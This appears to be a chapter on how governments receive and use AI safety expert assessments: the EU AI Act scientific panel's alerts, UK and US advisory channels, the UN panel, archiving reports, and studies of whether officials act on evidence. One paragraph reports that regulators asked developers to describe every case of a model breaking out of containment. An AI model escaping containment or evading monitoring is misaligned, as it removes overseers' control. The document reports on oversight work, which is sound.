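People who summarise an assessment report often turn its findings into recommendations. In their report, Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations. But IISD, a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, wrote that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk and "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues had said that layering makes risk management more robust, and had listed infrastructure among the measures that help a society recover from harm.

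An expert finding about what works can easily sound like a recommendation. A minister who reads it that way may tell parliament that a hundred international experts support a policy on which they took no position. An opponent who checks will then have a reason to call the whole report political. Advisers can avoid this by putting the experts' findings and their own recommendations in separate paragraphs of a briefing.

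### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Union has given one expert body a formal way to prompt a regulator, which most such bodies lack. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for this body, a scientific panel of independent experts. Under a 2025 implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the panel is meant to support enforcement and advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

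The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. According to an unofficial guide, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members can issue one if they have reason to suspect either of two things:

- a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union
- a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations

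The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert and must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

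These thresholds are clearer than the UN panel's "broad consensus", but an alert does not necessarily mean that the experts agree. If all 60 members vote, 31 can issue an alert over the objections of the other 29, and they need only a well-founded suspicion. That is sensible for a warning system, where a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. But an adviser who wants to use an alert as evidence of expert opinion needs to know how the members voted.

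The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, people's ability to monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Members then contributed questions to formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, explains that the companies had to describe every case in which a model broke out of containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since. It mentions no qualified alert.

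Governments outside the EU may learn little from the companies' replies, because panel members must keep business information confidential. These governments can read the panel's published opinions and its members' declarations of interest, which the Commission has put online.

The EU panel overlaps with the other expert bodies too. Yoshua Bengio is on it, and at least ten of its 60 members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped write, advised on or informally reviewed the 2026 safety report.

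EU officials who want recommendations can also turn to the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission on request or on its own initiative. In November 2026, the Group published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on governing AI for safety, security and human agency.

### Advisers in London and Washington

The British and American channels have no powers over AI companies. They offer access to decision-makers, or a reputation for careful work.

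| Channel | Basis | Powers | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Article 68 of the AI Act | Can issue alerts and ask for requests to developers | The AI Office and national authorities |
| UK chief scientific advisers | Government appointments, without a statute | None beyond access to ministers | The prime minister, cabinet and departments |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | An office of Parliament | None | MPs and peers |
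| US National Academies | A charter from Congress, 1863 | None | Federal agencies and Congress |
| UN panel on AI | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | None | All member states |

The British government has a chief scientific adviser, and most departments have their own. Ministers are free to reject their advice. The system's great advantage is that an adviser can correct a figure in person before the minister repeats it in public. The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief adviser, wrote about the future risks of frontier AI for the Bletchley summit in 2023 and then published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In July 2025 it worked with the Cabinet Office on a public analysis of chronic risks, including AI, that wear down a country's economy or security over years. Ministers depend on the AI Security Institute for tests of the newest models.

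MPs and peers, including those in opposition, can use briefings from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. Its staff interview specialists, have outsiders review their drafts and publish short briefings that make no recommendations. In early 2025 the office published two on AI in mental healthcare, one about opportunities and one about ethics and regulation. The briefings are free and written for people with no technical training, so a small foreign ministry could use them too.

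In the United States, federal agencies can commission a consensus study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. A committee of volunteers writes the study, and other specialists review it before publication. Under a 1997 law, an agency may not use the advice if the government managed or controlled the committee. In 2025 the Academies published a study on machine learning in safety-critical systems and another, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, on whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

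The second study shows how slow this route can be. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and it came out in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. The committee concluded that AI tools could help to design simple structures such as toxins but that none could design a new virus. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had guided the models with a known virus, so their result does not flatly contradict the committee, but an adviser who quoted the committee's conclusion that autumn should have mentioned the newer result.

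### What reaches 193 governments

The UN panel's readers range from governments with their own AI laboratories to governments with no AI specialists. The United Nations releases the panel's assessments to all 193 member states at the same time, through the panel's website and an annual presentation at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first presentation took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The panel can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, giving diplomats more chances to ask questions.

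The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, but the full report only in English and French. Diplomats who work in the other four languages therefore received the summary's claims without the chapters needed to check them, and had just five days between publication and the start of the dialogue.

Machine translation can fill some of the gap. It works well for the UN's official languages, although an official should check every number and negation against the English text. It is riskier for smaller languages. A Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the panel's warning that developers train current models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages, and that translations into some languages are full of errors.

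Officials who rely on news coverage have the same problem as ministers who rely on briefings. The Reuters story reported the panel's finding on control as "few methods available for controlling highly autonomous AI systems", but the panel had written that *reliable* methods were lacking. Unlike the panel's sentence, the story might lead readers to ask which few methods work.

A government without technical staff can still use the report. Its diplomats can use the findings as a starting point in negotiations, instead of depending on what larger states or companies tell them. Its officials can turn findings into questions for suppliers. For example, a health ministry buying a diagnostic chatbot can ask whether the supplier has tested it in the languages its patients speak, and refuse to buy it without the results.

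Judging those results is harder, and these governments would need more than a report to do it. A university department, an office shared by several neighbouring countries, or a UN help desk that answered specific questions about the report could judge the results for them. The help desk would probably be more useful to them than another thematic brief.

### Keeping the report findable

Officials may need a report years after it came out, to see what the government knew when it made a decision. Web links are an unreliable way to find it. Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues found in 2014 that half of the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the material the justices had cited. In the summer of 2025, the website that hosted the US national climate assessments went offline, even though the law requires the government to produce them. People could still read the assessments because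 libraries and other organisations had kept copies.

Bengio and colleagues released the International AI Safety Report under the UK's Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, translate and adapt the text if they acknowledge the source. Other copies can therefore stay available if the British government stops hosting the report. A ministry should save the file with the date of download, and cite the edition and page as well as the link.

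National pages help people find the report but can introduce mistakes. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* names the country's representative on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and four Australian organisations that contributed. This tells an Australian official with a question whom to call, which is more useful than the general address in the report. But the department dates the publication to 3 February 2025, a year too early, and did not correct the date when it updated the page in June 2026. Readers who rely on that date could confuse the second edition with the first and think its evidence is a year older than it is.

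Mistakes do less harm if publishers correct them openly. DARPA put a note under its results giving the old total, the new one and the resulting percentages, so an adviser who had quoted 77% could see why the figure had changed. The note is undated, so readers can't tell from it whether the correction came in time for the safety report. DARPA also promised to release the competition's data, which would let outsiders check how many flaws each system found. Saeri and colleagues did something similar with the ratings from their Delphi study.

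Keeping the summaries available requires funding after the summit ends. The safety report relies on the UK, and even its contact address belongs to a UK government department. Storing documents costs very little compared with writing them. The secretariat could deposit each edition, update and list of corrections in a national library or university archive, under a permanent identifier that would still work if the main website closed.

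### Whether officials use the evidence

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results.

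In the second experiment, the researchers invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about sending taxpayers reminder letters, a cheap way to collect more tax. They later checked which municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the session made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to do so, an increase of about a third. Because the invitations were random, the researchers could attribute this difference to the session rather than to better-run towns being keener to attend.

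Inviting people to a session has a smaller average effect than attending has, because some people don't come. If 40% of those invited attended, an effect of 10 points on them would raise the average across all invited municipalities by only 4 points. Sending every government a report is more like an invitation than a session, because many will not open it.

AI risk is also a harder subject than reminder letters. The mayors learned about one inexpensive measure that had worked elsewhere and that they could adopt themselves. A minister who reads that methods of controlling AI agents are unreliable has no such measure to adopt. The Brazilian result is therefore encouraging for specific findings, such as a test that catches a known fault, but it is weak evidence of how officials would respond to broad warnings.

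Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos found that even officials who had asked for the evidence often did not use it. They followed up 73 experiments that 30 US cities had run to improve their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the results did little to predict adoption. Cities were far more likely to change a message they already sent than to start sending a new one. An adviser with a finding about AI should probably try to add it to an existing form, contract or inspection.

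The Brazilian experiment would be hard to repeat with national governments because there are too few of them. Suppose researchers briefed half of the 193 UN member states, and 40% of the briefed states adopted some measure, compared with 30% of the rest. The margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 13 points, so the result could easily be chance. Researchers studying international reports have to look at individual decisions instead.

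Officials can follow references from a California law back to the first International AI Safety Report in two steps. The law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its opening findings refer to the working group behind the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested. The California report cites the international report and uses its three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

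That path does not show that the safety report changed the law. California's legislature passed a bill with similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports in 2024, and Newsom vetoed it before the first full safety report came out. The California report's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also helped write the second safety report, so the shared categories may partly reflect this overlap. The working group may well have made the new law easier to pass, but the outcome might have been the same if its report had not cited the safety report.

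A citation shows only that somebody knew of a report and thought it worth mentioning. To show influence, a researcher would need evidence that the decision would otherwise have been different, such as a draft that officials changed after a briefing, or a minister's note explaining the decision. The EU panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are stronger evidence of influence than the Californian citation, because the experts' contribution went directly into an official act. But the AI Office might have asked the same questions without the panel, and a researcher would need its earlier drafts to find out. Officials could leave better evidence by recording, with each decision, which finding they relied on and what they had planned to do before reading it.
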